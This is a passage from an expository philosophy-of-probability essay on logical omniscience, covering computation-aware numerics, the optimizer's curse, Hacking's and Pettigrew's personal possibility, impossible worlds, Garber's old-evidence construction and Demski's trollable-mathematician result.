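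For example, suppose the value to be predicted has a variance of 1 before any data. Two observations, each also with variance 1, are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the value. Using both lowers the variance to 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. A solver that processes one observation at a time and stops after the first has a variance of 0.64, of which 0.28 is mathematical uncertainty and 0.36 is computational.

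In *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), the starting distribution for v has mean 0 and covariance K⁻¹, the inverse of K. This is the right distribution for someone who knows where the observations are but has not yet seen their values. The program already has those values, y, in memory, and K and y together determine v. If the solver's steps don't depend on y, its combined uncertainty is exactly what a Statistician would have if a Stooge reported a few weighted sums of the observations and withheld the rest. That uncertainty is therefore coherent only for a reasoner who lacks most of the data the program has in memory.

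Calculating in this way is still useful in practice, because someone who stopped early and reported only the mathematical uncertainty would claim more precision than the computation had achieved. *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* applies the method to robots with limited computing power, where such overconfidence could make the controller unstable. The safer method is also slower, since each iteration takes time proportional to N², whereas cruder approximations need only time proportional to N. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the same approach from solving equations to calculating functions of matrices.

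### Whether the stated uncertainty is accurate

A coherent method can still state an error that does not resemble the real one, as the Brownian prior shows. *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) therefore makes calibration a condition for Bayesian numerical methods to be viable. Under this condition, 95 per cent intervals should contain the true answer 95 per cent of the time. An interval for a single integral either contains the answer or does not, so a 95 per cent rate makes sense only for a class of problems or for a method with some randomness in it. The same method can be calibrated for one class and not for another.

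Some recent results are encouraging. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) presents a solver that works on different stretches of time in parallel, and reports that the solver's forecasts stayed well calibrated in experiments when it stopped early. In *Bernstein-von Mises Theorems for Bayesian Probabilistic Numerics*, Gaudlitz and Wang (2026) consider a broad class of differential equations and an agent that starts with a normal prior over solutions, then receives N noisy readings of one side of the equation at random points. They prove that as N grows, the agent's posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. They also prove that, under a further condition, the error of the agent's estimate has the same distribution in the limit, so the stated uncertainty becomes accurate.

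These theorems depend on the random points and the noise, which supply the frequencies for checking the agent's credences. An exact calculation on known inputs has no random points or noise.

Supporters of the approach do not ask for a distribution over the result of every calculation. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) says one benefit they claim is being able to carry numerical uncertainty through a chain of computations and see how it affects the final answer. But the paper accepts that numerical error is often negligible, in which case no further action is needed. A defender of the requirement would have to explain why an agent that reports no uncertainty in those cases is dogmatic.

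### Searching for the best option

Bayesian optimisation applies the same idea to searches. An engineer may want the wing shape with the least drag and have a simulation that takes ten hours per shape. The code determines the drag of every shape, so a coherent engineer who knew the code would already know which is best. The engineer instead treats drag as an unknown function of shape, usually with a Gaussian process as the prior, and counts each run of the simulation as an observation. The mathematics would be the same for tests of real wings in a wind tunnel, where the uncertainty would be empirical.

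After each run, the engineer has a predicted mean score and a standard deviation for every untested shape. A common rule is to test next the shape with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far. Suppose higher scores are better and the best so far is 10. Shape A has a predicted score of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and shape B has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is about 0.0004 for A and 0.40 for B. The engineer should test B, although it will probably score lower than A, because it has a much better chance of beating 10 by a wide margin.

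The engineer can use these credences to decide which shapes to test next, whether or not the answer could in principle have been deduced from the code. But the credences depend on the Brownian prior, which can mislead. If the true function has a narrow peak between the tested shapes and the prior makes such peaks very improbable, the engineer may never look there.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best of several rough estimates leads to a predictable error, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an approximate calculation estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three usually has a positive error, and its average is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. An agent that trusts the highest estimate therefore expects an average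 of about 0.85 and gets 0. This average rises with the number of options, to about 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

A prior can correct this. Suppose the agent believes that the options' values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors have the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, its expected value for each option is then half the estimate. More generally, if the values have variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the agent should multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²).

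If these beliefs are accurate, picking the highest option introduces no further error. The agent has already conditionalised on all three estimates, and they determine which is highest, so learning which one won tells it nothing new. If the beliefs are wrong, halving the estimates may remove only part of the error:

| The actual situation | Average highest estimate | After halving | Average true value of the chosen option |
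|---|---|---|---|
| Values and errors both have standard deviation 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All options are worth 0, errors have standard deviation 1 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Values have standard deviation 1, errors have standard deviation 2 | 1.89 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The curse gives defenders of the requirement an argument that the charge of dogmatism did not provide. An agent without credences may be willing to change its mind and still be repeatedly disappointed, because it trusts its highest estimate. But the argument does not apply to every such agent. The dispatcher's second program, which keeps the shortest route it has found, calculates each route's length exactly from the table, so its figure for the winning route contains no error to correct.

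If an agent does rely on rough estimates, the correction can change which option it should choose. Suppose again that values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and another has an estimate of 1.2 with an error of standard deviation 2. Bayes' rule reduces the estimates to 0.80 and 0.24, so the first option is better. If all the errors have the same standard deviation, the order of the options stays the same, so the correction matters only when the agent compares the top option with something outside the list, such as a sure payment of 0.5.

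An agent can also correct its estimates without Bayes' rule. Suppose a planner has found from past choices among three options that the option with the highest estimate turns out to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. The planner could then subtract 0.85 from the highest estimate. When all three options are worth 0, this removes the whole error on average, while the agent that halves its estimates still overestimates its chosen option by an average of 0.42.

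## Probability over what the agent has not ruled out

Savage's gambler is incoherent because nine of the ten digits are impossible under the theory, even though the gambler cannot tell which nine. Several philosophers have therefore kept the axioms of probability but changed what counts as possible, so that a digit stays possible until the agent rules it out.

### Hacking's personal possibility

Hacking proposed this in 1967. In his version, a sentence is possible for a person if the person does not know that it is false. The axioms then apply relative to what the person knows:

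1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. P(A) = 1 if the person knows A.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if the person knows that A and B are not both true.

The gambler knows the definition of π but does not know that it implies the remote digit is 7, so giving 7 a credence of 0.1 breaks no rule. But the gambler knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so the ten credences must add up to 1. A credence of 0.15 in each digit is still incoherent, because the gambler can add the credences and see that they total 1.5.

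Hacking revised the Dutch book theorem to match. In his version, a person is incoherent only if a bettor who knows no more than that person can be sure of winning. Such a bettor can sell the gambler with credences of 0.15 ten tickets, one for each possible digit, each paying $1 if that digit is correct. The bettor collects $1.50 and pays out $1. The bettor would have to compute the digit to be sure of beating a gambler with credences of 0.1, and would then know more than the gambler.

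Personal possibility gives the least demanding of a range of theories, one that does not require people to know any particular consequence of what they know. A more demanding theory might require anyone who knows A and knows "if A then B" to know B as well. Each such condition removes some possibilities, and the most demanding theory, which is the standard one, leaves only what is logically possible. Hacking kept to the least demanding theory. *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* quotes his worry that such conditions "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

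### Pettigrew's extension

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has extended Hacking's idea to de Finetti's penalty argument and to changes of credence over time. In both the betting argument and the penalty argument, credences are irrational if some alternative does better in every possible situation, so the result depends on which situations count as possible. If only the actual situation counted, anyone who accepted a losing bet would be irrational, because refusing it would have been better in the only situation considered. Pettigrew thinks rationality means doing the best one can from one's own limited point of view, so he counts exactly the situations that the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

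On this view, an agent's credences are coherent if they are a weighted average of the combinations of truth values that the agent has not ruled out. Suppose the agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

| What the person has noticed | Open combinations | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Nothing beyond credences from 0 to 1 |
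| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| Also, A and B are not both true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

In this theory, a person learns by removing possibilities. If they already had a credence in the sentence they learn, Pettigrew's rule is ordinary conditionalisation. But the person who notices that C is "A or B" may never have had a credence in that claim. In such cases, the old credences must come from some set of weights on the open combinations. The person should drop the combinations now excluded and scale up the other weights until they sum to 1. Pettigrew proves that any plan for learning that breaks this rule exposes the person to a Dutch book across the possibilities they have not ruled out. Some alternative pair of old and new credences also has a lower total penalty than the plan's in all of those possibilities.

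For example, someone who knows that C is "A or B" might have credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The weights must then be 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If a truth table shows that A and B are not both true, dividing the remaining weights by their total, 10/12, gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C.

This person has learned something by reasoning and has responded with a version of Bayes' rule, which is much of what the requirement asks. However, the rule and the person's credences in individual sentences do not always settle the new credences. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C, and has not noticed that C is "A or B". The weights could be equal on all eight combinations of truth values, or split equally between "all true" and "all false". When the person notices the relation, the credence in C rises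 to 3/4 in the first case and stays at 1/2 in the second.

### Gaifman's local algebras

Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal limits inferences rather than starting from what a person knows. Gaifman builds a small algebra from a finite stock of sentences relevant to the problem and applies the ordinary probability axioms to it. An algebra here is a collection of propositions that includes the negation of each member and the "and" and "or" of any two. One sentence counts as following from others only if it can be proved from them using only sentences in the stock.

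The earlier equation, 347 × 288 = 99,936, has a short proof that rewrites the product as 347 × 300 − 347 × 12, which is 104,100 − 4,164. If the stock contains the equation but not the lines of this or any other proof, a credence of 0.5 is coherent. Once the person adds those lines to the stock, coherence requires a credence of 1. So a person's permissible doubts depend on which sentences their stock contains.

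Seidenfeld and his co-authors doubt that any such algebra matches what a person is unsure of. For example, two long formulas may be equivalent without the person having noticed. If the algebra treats them as one proposition, the person can't have different credences in them. If it treats them as unrelated, it also leaves out the connections between their parts that the person has noticed. The modeller has to find a stock and a set of inferences that capture the connections the person has noticed and no others, and people's understanding may be too uneven for that.

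### Whether the theory demands anything

Under Hacking's rules, a person may be 80 per cent confident that it is raining and only 50 per cent confident that it is raining or snowing, as long as they do not know that the first implies the second. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that anyone unaware of their own incoherence would then be rational. Hacking's bettor cannot exploit a mistake that the person has missed, because the bettor must have missed it too.

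Dogramaci makes a related charge against Robbie Williams, who applies the axioms to "doxastic" possibilities, meaning whatever might be true by a person's own lights. Williams wanted to allow doubt even about "A or not-A", since some philosophers reject instances of it to escape paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in rain, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in rain or snow. These credences look incoherent if the person thinks that rain and snow exclude each other, but we can always say instead that, for this person, it might both rain and snow, in which case the credences break no rule. Dogramaci thinks this second description will always be the better one, because it has no drawbacks and avoids a charge of irrationality, and that the theory would therefore be vacuous.

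Williams suggested in reply that what a person takes to be possible may depend on more than their credences and what they say. For example, someone who accepts classical logic might rule out every possibility in which a contradiction is true, even while sincerely saying that a contradiction might be true. That would make violations possible. But anyone who accepted classical logic and was certain of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be certain of Fermat's Last Theorem.

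Pettigrew answers the charge for his own theory. He grants that there is no sentence that everybody must be certain of, but it does not follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. For example, he has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not-q then not-p", and so has ruled out every situation in which it fails. If some malfunction left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be irrational. This answer assumes that there is a fact about what a person has ruled out, separate from their credences. Pettigrew thinks there is, because reasoning and setting credences are different processes. But he leaves open exactly when a piece of reasoning rules something out, and without an account of that, it is hard to tell whether a person is irrational or has ruled out less than they seemed to.

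A person might also escape every demand by never reasoning. Pettigrew responds with Good's argument about free evidence, on which one ought to reason when the expected benefit to one's later decisions outweighs the resources used. A logic teacher who doubts a simple law is therefore easier to criticise than a beginner, who would need more effort to check it. This also answers Foley's question about why ideal agents should know all of logic but not the weather in Lima. An agent who can reason without using any resources has every reason to complete the reasoning, but may still need resources to make observations.

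### Rules for reasoning

Dogramaci prefers to tie the rules to knowledge, as Hacking does, but makes two changes. First, the rules cover what people are in a position to know, so nobody can avoid them by refusing to believe something obvious. Second, as in his account of Kelly's case, the rules apply only to sentences that the person is considering or ought to consider.

He then argues that rules about credences at a single time follow from more basic rules about how to reason. He suggests several:

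- If you are considering A together with evidence that puts you in a position to know it, become certain of A on the basis of that evidence.
- If you can know that A is not true without B, but you are less confident of B than of A, raise your credence in B or lower your credence in A.
- If you can know that exactly one of several claims is true, revise your credences in them so that they add up to 1.

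A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed the murder would break the last rule by keeping a credence of 0.7 in each one's guilt. Dogramaci doesn't mind that some of his rules overlap. Mathematicians want a short list of axioms, but he sees no reason to expect the basic rules of good reasoning to form one.

These rules explain why a mathematician should become certain of a theorem when they grasp its proof and not before. They give less guidance about credences before then. The second rule lets the person choose which credence to change, whereas conditionalisation would settle both. Dogramaci also found it hard to state when a person should *not* be certain. A gambler could guess that the digit is 7, become certain of it and give every other digit a credence of 0 without breaking any of the rules above.

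### Impossible worlds

A more formal way to represent mathematical doubt uses worlds, which are descriptions of how everything might be. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed including impossible worlds, which violate logic but look possible to a limited reasoner. For example, the axioms of arithmetic might be true in such a world while "347 × 288 = 99,936" is false. A person's credence in a sentence is then the total probability of the worlds, possible or impossible, in which the sentence is true.

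The result depends on how far the impossible worlds may depart from classical logic. Some logicians require them to obey a weaker logic. The person must then be omniscient about that logic, which is still too demanding. Others let any set of sentences describe a world. The person's credences can then violate even the simplest entailments, so Eells's complaint applies again.

Skipper and Bjerring explain why we can't compromise by requiring impossible worlds to respect only trivial inferences. Every difficult inference is a chain of simple steps, as Dogramaci noted, so a world that breaks a difficult inference must also break a trivial one somewhere along the proof. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about credences. So Hacking's ladder has no rung on which people must respect every obvious inference but may miss difficult ones.

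Skipper and Bjerring therefore allow impossible worlds with any degree of logical disorder, and describe a person's logical ability by a set of inference rules and the number of steps, n, that the person can take. Suppose the only rule is that one may infer either part of an "and" sentence. Someone with n = 1 can infer "A and B" from "(A and B) and (A and B)", and can infer A from "A and B", but cannot infer A from "(A and B) and (A and B)", because that takes two steps.

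They prove that if B follows from A within n steps, a person with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B by some reasoning of at most n steps. Similarly, the person can become certain of any theorem provable in n steps. Neither result requires the person to have that credence already.

The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what people can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a theory of rationality need not say which inferences to make, just as it need not say which evidence to gather. They share Harman's worry about clutter. On their account, though, a person who could easily finish a calculation but stops one step short has done nothing irrational.

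### Information available for some purposes

Elga and Rayo give each person more than one set of credences and keep each set coherent. They start with two people trying to complete a word that has four blanks followed by "MT". Both know how to spell "dreamt". One fills it in, while the other is stuck but would answer at once if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "MT". Both have the information, but only the first has it available for completing the word.

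Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table, which lists kinds of situation and gives a coherent set of credences for each. The stuck solver has a high credence in the spelling of "dreamt" when someone has mentioned the word and a low credence otherwise. The person should choose the action with the highest expected value according to the credences for their current situation.

A person can be logically competent without having all their logical knowledge available at once. In each situation, it is enough to be certain that "and", "or" and "not" work normally for the sentences the person has in mind. Gottlob Frege, for example, built a system of mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent. He understood every rule in it, but he did not have the facts that produced the contradiction available together until Bertrand Russell sent him the crucial instance.

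These credences cover some worlds in which words such as "and" have unusual meanings. This resembles Stalnaker's view that mathematical doubts are about words, which faces the objection that a competent person already knows what the words mean. Elga and Rayo can reply that such a person has each fact about the words' meanings available in some situation, but need not have all of them available in any one set of credences.

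They model reasoning as a series of shifts of attention. In their example, Professor Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this immediately. He looks at its parts one at a time. Each time, he becomes certain of how "and", "or" or "not" works for the parts in view, and conditionalises all his sets of credences on this. After enough steps, his credence in the sentence is 0 and he declines the bet. Watson can also judge the decision to keep thinking by its expected value.

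Elga and Rayo accept that their simple version still sometimes demands too much, and credit Dogramaci with an example. A poker player's credence that the next card is an ace is 4/52, that it is a heart 13/52, and that it is the ace of hearts 1/52. If "ace" and "heart" are the sentences under consideration, the model requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "ace or heart", though most people would forgive the player for being slightly off.

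### A truth table, one row at a time

The same truth-table problem can test all of these models. A logic student has to decide whether "if (if (if p then q) then p), then p" is a tautology. The student knows that an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| p | q | if p then q | if (if p then q) then p | The whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
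| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

It seems reasonable for the student to be unsure at first and grow more confident with each row, but on the standard theory the student must be certain from the start.

Personal possibility handles the case well. Before filling in the table, the student has not ruled out any of the 16 ways the last column could turn out. Suppose the student has credence 0.9 that each row will end in "true" and treats the rows as independent. The credence that the formula is a tautology is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and it rises to 1 as the student conditionalises on each result. The theory does not require the figure of 0.9, and a student with credence 0.5 for each row would start with a credence of about 0.06 that the formula is a tautology.

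We can apply Skipper and Bjerring's model by treating each of the 16 outcomes as a world and filling in a row as one step. The model permits a course of reasoning that adds the correct result for each row to every world, then adds "the formula is a tautology" to any world where all four rows now include "true". The student's credence in that claim takes the same values as before. But the model only adds sentences to worlds, and each world keeps its original probability. A world that started with "row 1 ends in false" therefore still contains both that sentence and "the formula is not a tautology".

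| Rows checked | Credence that it is a tautology, in both models | Credence that it is not, if the student rules out possibilities | Credence that it is not, in Skipper and Bjerring's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.34 |

By the end, the student would pay $1.34 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. Even a bettor who knew no more than the student could profit from that. One could repair the model by discarding any world that comes to contain both a sentence and its negation, and rescaling the rest. The step would then be conditionalising.

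Elga and Rayo's model, extended to "if … then", fits a student who works down the columns of a truth table. When the student attends to p, q and "if p then q", they become certain of how the column for "if p then q" depends on the columns for p and q. Two more steps settle the last column. To describe a student who works across the rows, the model would need a different account of what is obvious at each moment. Elga and Rayo expect a realistic account of what is obvious to be messy and to vary with its purpose.

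### Access and ignorance

Schwarz thinks that many revisions of Bayesianism reproduce people's judgements without explaining why people fail to see what follows from what they know. The logic student already knew the rule for "if … then", and in that sense had everything needed to fill in the table. If the student's problem is access to this information, it is misleading to say the student failed to rule out a world in which row 3 ends in "false". The student has no idea what such a world would be like.

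However, the student is more like Savage's gambler than the chess player who overlooks a mate. The student can bet on how row 3 will end before working it out, and a model that assigns 0.1 to "false" describes those bets correctly, even if it does not explain them.

Each of the last two models explains something the other does not. Schwarz objected to fragmentation that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. Skipper and Bjerring's limit on steps explains this, since combining more facts usually takes more steps. But it does not explain the stuck crossword solver, who needs only one fact and cannot find it. Elga and Rayo explain the solver, but they assume for simplicity that memory is perfect and that once a person has attended to information, it is available in every later situation. On these assumptions, a person who considered eight facts in turn would have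 no trouble combining them.

Schwarz thinks a better model would describe how people retrieve information in the form they need for a decision. Retrieval may fail because the mind has indexed the information badly or because converting it to that form is too hard. One should not assume that people store the information as sentences. He is not sure that a simple, general theory of retrieval exists, since the failures may depend on details of particular minds that a theory of credences leaves out.

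## Learning a proof by Bayes' rule

A student filling in a truth table can list in advance every way the rows might turn out, then conditionalise on each row. Finding a proof is harder to model. The best-known attempt to model it arose from a problem about evidence in physics.

The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly from one orbit to the next. Newton's theory left 45 ± 5 arcseconds of this shift per century unexplained. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity predicts an extra 43. Howson (2017) recounts in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that Einstein wrote that the discovery gave him heart palpitations, and that physicists have treated the shift as powerful evidence for the theory ever since.

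Bayesians have trouble explaining how the shift in Mercury's perihelion supports general relativity. Let H be the theory and E the shift. Astronomers had known about E for decades, so P(E) was already 1. Then P(H and E) = P(H), and conditionalising on E gives P(H | E) = P(H). The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that known facts therefore seem unable to support a new theory, which is called the problem of old evidence.

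In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber attributes the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience and proposes dropping it. An omniscient Einstein would have known that his theory entailed the shift, and his initial credence in the theory would have taken this into account. The real Einstein had to discover the entailment, and doing so raised his confidence in the theory. But if a scientist designs a theory to yield a known fact, discovering that it does so does not raise confidence in it.

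### Garber's construction

I. J. Good suggested that someone who learns that H entails E should raise P(E | H) to 1 and then adjust their other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objects that this does not determine whether P(H) should go up or down. Worse, when E is old evidence, P(E | H) is already 1, so there is nothing to adjust.

Garber wanted the agent to conditionalise on the entailment itself, which requires a credence in it between 0 and 1. He gets one in four steps:

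1. Start with only the sentences that matter to the problem, such as H and E, and whatever one can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". Garber compares the result to a pocket calculator, as opposed to a robot that can reason about all of science.
2. For any two of these sentences A and B, add a new sentence, "A entails B". Treat it as atomic, meaning that the theory ignores its internal structure, just as it ignores the structure of H.
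3. Count every assignment of true or false to the atomic sentences as a possible situation. Coherence then requires certainty only about tautologies, and "H entails E" is not one.
4. Tie the new sentences to ordinary inference by requiring that P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

The fourth step requires zero credence in any situation where A is true, A entails B, and B is false. So anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" must be certain of B.

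Garber proves that some coherent credences satisfy this condition while giving every sentence of the form "A entails B" a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. But the credences he uses in the proof can make "A entails B" equivalent to "not-A" when A is an ordinary contingent sentence, so learning that a theory entailed something would refute the theory. He therefore needs a second theorem, which establishes that, under mild restrictions on H and E, for any intermediate credences in H and in "H entails E", there are coherent credences on which E is certain and learning the entailment raises P(H).

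In his numerical example, the agent is certain of E and has credence 0.4 both in H and in "H entails E":

| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the agent finds a proof that H entails E, it drops the second column and divides the first by 0.4. Its credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. This is ordinary conditionalisation, and the agent was coherent by Garber's standard throughout.

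With the same totals but entries of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, learning the entailment would lower the credence in H to 0.25. So the construction shows that a coherent agent can become more confident in H by learning a proof, but not that Einstein should have.

### The omniscience that remains

Garber's agent must still be certain of every truth-functional tautology in its language, and checking tautologies is itself a hard problem. Oddly, if A entails B by truth tables alone, the agent must be certain of "if A then B" but may doubt the atomic sentence "A entails B". Garber replies that one can be certain a sentence is true without being certain it is logically valid, and he offers an optional rule to remove this doubt.

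Ellery Eells objected, according to Howson, that an agent may have to be certain of one conditional because it is a tautology, while doubting an entailment between two other sentences of exactly the same form. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

The formalism also places few constraints on what "entails" means. Garber notes that his condition still holds if one reads "A entails B" as "A and B". The condition doesn't require entailment to be transitive either, so an agent may be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, but have a credence of 0.1 that A entails C. Garber could add a rule against this, but each such rule brings the agent closer to omniscience. As it stands, his theory has nothing that corresponds to the intermediate lines of a proof, so it describes someone who hears from a reliable colleague that a proof exists at least as well as it describes someone who works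 through the proof.

### When a proof should raise confidence

By Bayes' rule, learning that H entails E supports H exactly when the entailment is more likely if H is true than if H is false. In Garber's example, the entailment has probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 if H is true and 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17 if H is false. Garber could not find an illuminating general description of when this condition holds.

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Richard Jeffrey tried to explain when discovering that a theory implies a known fact should raise our confidence in the theory. Newton expected that his theory of gravitation, if true, would explain the tides, so its success in explaining them supported it. But if a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, we would suspect that it implied everything and was therefore inconsistent.

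With help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey turned the thought about Newton into a theorem. Let S be the claim that H implies something definite about the tides, and T the claim that it implies the truth about them. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent is not already sure that H implies nothing false about the tides, so P(S) > P(T).
- Learning S alone would not make the agent less confident of H, so P(H | S) ≥ P(H).

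A true theory cannot imply a falsehood, so "H and S" has the same probability as "H and T". P(T) is smaller than P(S), so dividing that probability by P(T) gives a larger result. Therefore P(H | T) > P(H | S) ≥ P(H), and discovering that the theory gets the tides right supports the theory. For example, suppose P(H) = 0.3, P(S) = 0.8 and P(T) = 0.4, and that H and S are independent. Then P(H and T) = P(H and S) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the credence in H rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6.

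The credence doubled because of Jeffrey's assumptions. In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Sprenger (2015) describes John Earman's objection to them. If the agent thinks H is equally likely to imply the truth or the falsehood about E, then P(S) is twice P(T), and the assumptions imply that P(H) at least doubles. They therefore cannot hold if the agent's credence in H is already above 0.5, although a probable theory can surely gain from explaining a known fact.

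Sprenger also doubts the second assumption. A theory that makes a definite prediction about the tides is more useful to test, but it also runs a greater risk of being wrong, so making the prediction is hardly a reason to think the theory true. Earman suggested assuming instead that H is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation. Sprenger replies that this comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

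Later versions of Garber's approach drop strict entailment. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, let the agent learn that H satisfactorily explains E, and compare this with the claim that H's nearest competitor satisfactorily explains E. They need four assumptions about how these claims bear on H, but none about the value of P(E). Sprenger's solution combines Garber's approach with Howson's earlier suggestion to ask what E would do for someone who did not yet know it. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that Einstein already knew E and his confidence still rose. David Kinney, in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, concludes that both solutions are "either unsound or under-motivated".

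### Whether the proof is the evidence

Howson rejects the whole approach. Physicists say that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity, but on Garber's account the confirmation came from the logical fact that the theory entails the orbit. Howson finds it bizarre that pure mathematics should confirm a theory about the world. He grants that Einstein's discovery of the entailment caused the rise in confidence, but a drug could also have raised confidence without confirming the theory.

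Howson treats a probability as a relation between two propositions that, much like entailment, does not depend on what anyone knows. The observed shift has a probability of nearly 1 given general relativity and a tiny probability given the older theory. The ratio between these probabilities is enormous, so the shift strongly supports relativity unless relativity was extremely improbable to begin with. It does not matter when astronomers observed the shift.

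This may be the better account of why Mercury's orbit is evidence, but it doesn't help with the requirement, because the agent in Howson's calculation already knows what the theory entails. Howson says that logical omniscience is no more of a problem for probability than for deductive logic, which also counts many arguments as valid that nobody has recognised as such. He therefore has no model of the weeks when Einstein did not know what his theory predicted. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) proposes another account, in which a theory gains support as people become more confident that it is the only way to explain the known facts.

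### Choosing which theorems to show

Garber's agent considers a few entailments, whereas a mathematician has views about indefinitely many sentences and learns new theorems one at a time. The obvious Bayesian model of a mathematician is an agent that has credences in every sentence of arithmetic and conditionalises on each theorem as it is proved.

Abram Demski, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that such an agent is open to a strange kind of manipulation. Someone who tells it nothing but proved theorems can push its credence in an unsettled sentence as low or as high as they like. In the simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, the agent meets four conditions:

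- A program can calculate its credences.
- The credences obey the axioms of probability, with certainty about all tautologies. The agent need not recognise logical truths that depend on "for all" or "there is", which is why the earlier proofs that no computable agent can be coherent about arithmetic do not rule it out.
- It gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic a credence above 0.
- It conditionalises on each theorem it is shown.

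To lower the agent's credence in a sentence x, the manipulator proceeds as follows:

1. Find a theorem t that the agent considers no more than 50 per cent likely on the supposition that x is true. There must be one. Otherwise the agent's credences given x would be above one half for every provable sentence and below one half for every refutable one, and a program could use them to tell the two kinds apart. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.
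2. Show the agent a proof of "if x then t". This is a theorem because t is.
3. Let the agent conditionalise. If x is false, "if x then t" is automatically true. If x is true, it has a probability of at most one half. By Bayes' rule, the odds on x fall by at least half.
4. Repeat. The agent's new credences meet the same conditions, so there is always another suitable theorem.

An agent that starts with credence 0.5 in x has credence of at most 1/3 after one round, 1/5 after two and 1/1,025 after ten. To raise the credence, the manipulator does the same to not-x. Demski proves that some sentences are never settled, and the manipulator can keep the agent's credence in those sentences swinging between values near 0 and near 1. The agent can be nearly certain that a provable sentence is false just before seeing the proof.

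Each step looks reasonable on its own. Demski compares it to learning of the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle about selecting one member from each set in a collection, and some people become less confident in the axiom when they learn of the theorem. The only problem is that the manipulator can keep finding such consequences, for or against x, whether or not x is true.

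*You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski's sequel, argues that predicting the next theorem does not help the agent. Suppose a manipulator goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order, showing the agent "if x then t" for each theorem t. The agent's credence in x can stay above some positive bound only if it gives positive credence to x and all of these implications together, and so to all the theorems together. No computable agent of this kind can do that. An agent with far more computing power than the manipulator is therefore still vulnerable, unless it has already proved the theorems.

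An agent that searches for proofs must do so in some order, and an unlucky order would have the same effect as a manipulator. This is Demski's main worry, and it is a serious one for the requirement. An agent could conditionalise perfectly on the results of its own reasoning and still have a credence in x that mostly reflected where it had happened to look.

### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's agent learns that "if x then t" is true, but doesn't consider why it saw that theorem rather than another. A statistician would say it is ignoring a selection effect. Someone who sees ten red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a machine picked them at random or a friend picked out red ones.

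*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat that does take account of it:

1. Give every sentence S a fixed chance μ(S) of being drawn, with all the chances above 0 and adding up to 1.
2. Imagine drawing sentences one after another for ever, throwing back any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by truth tables alone.
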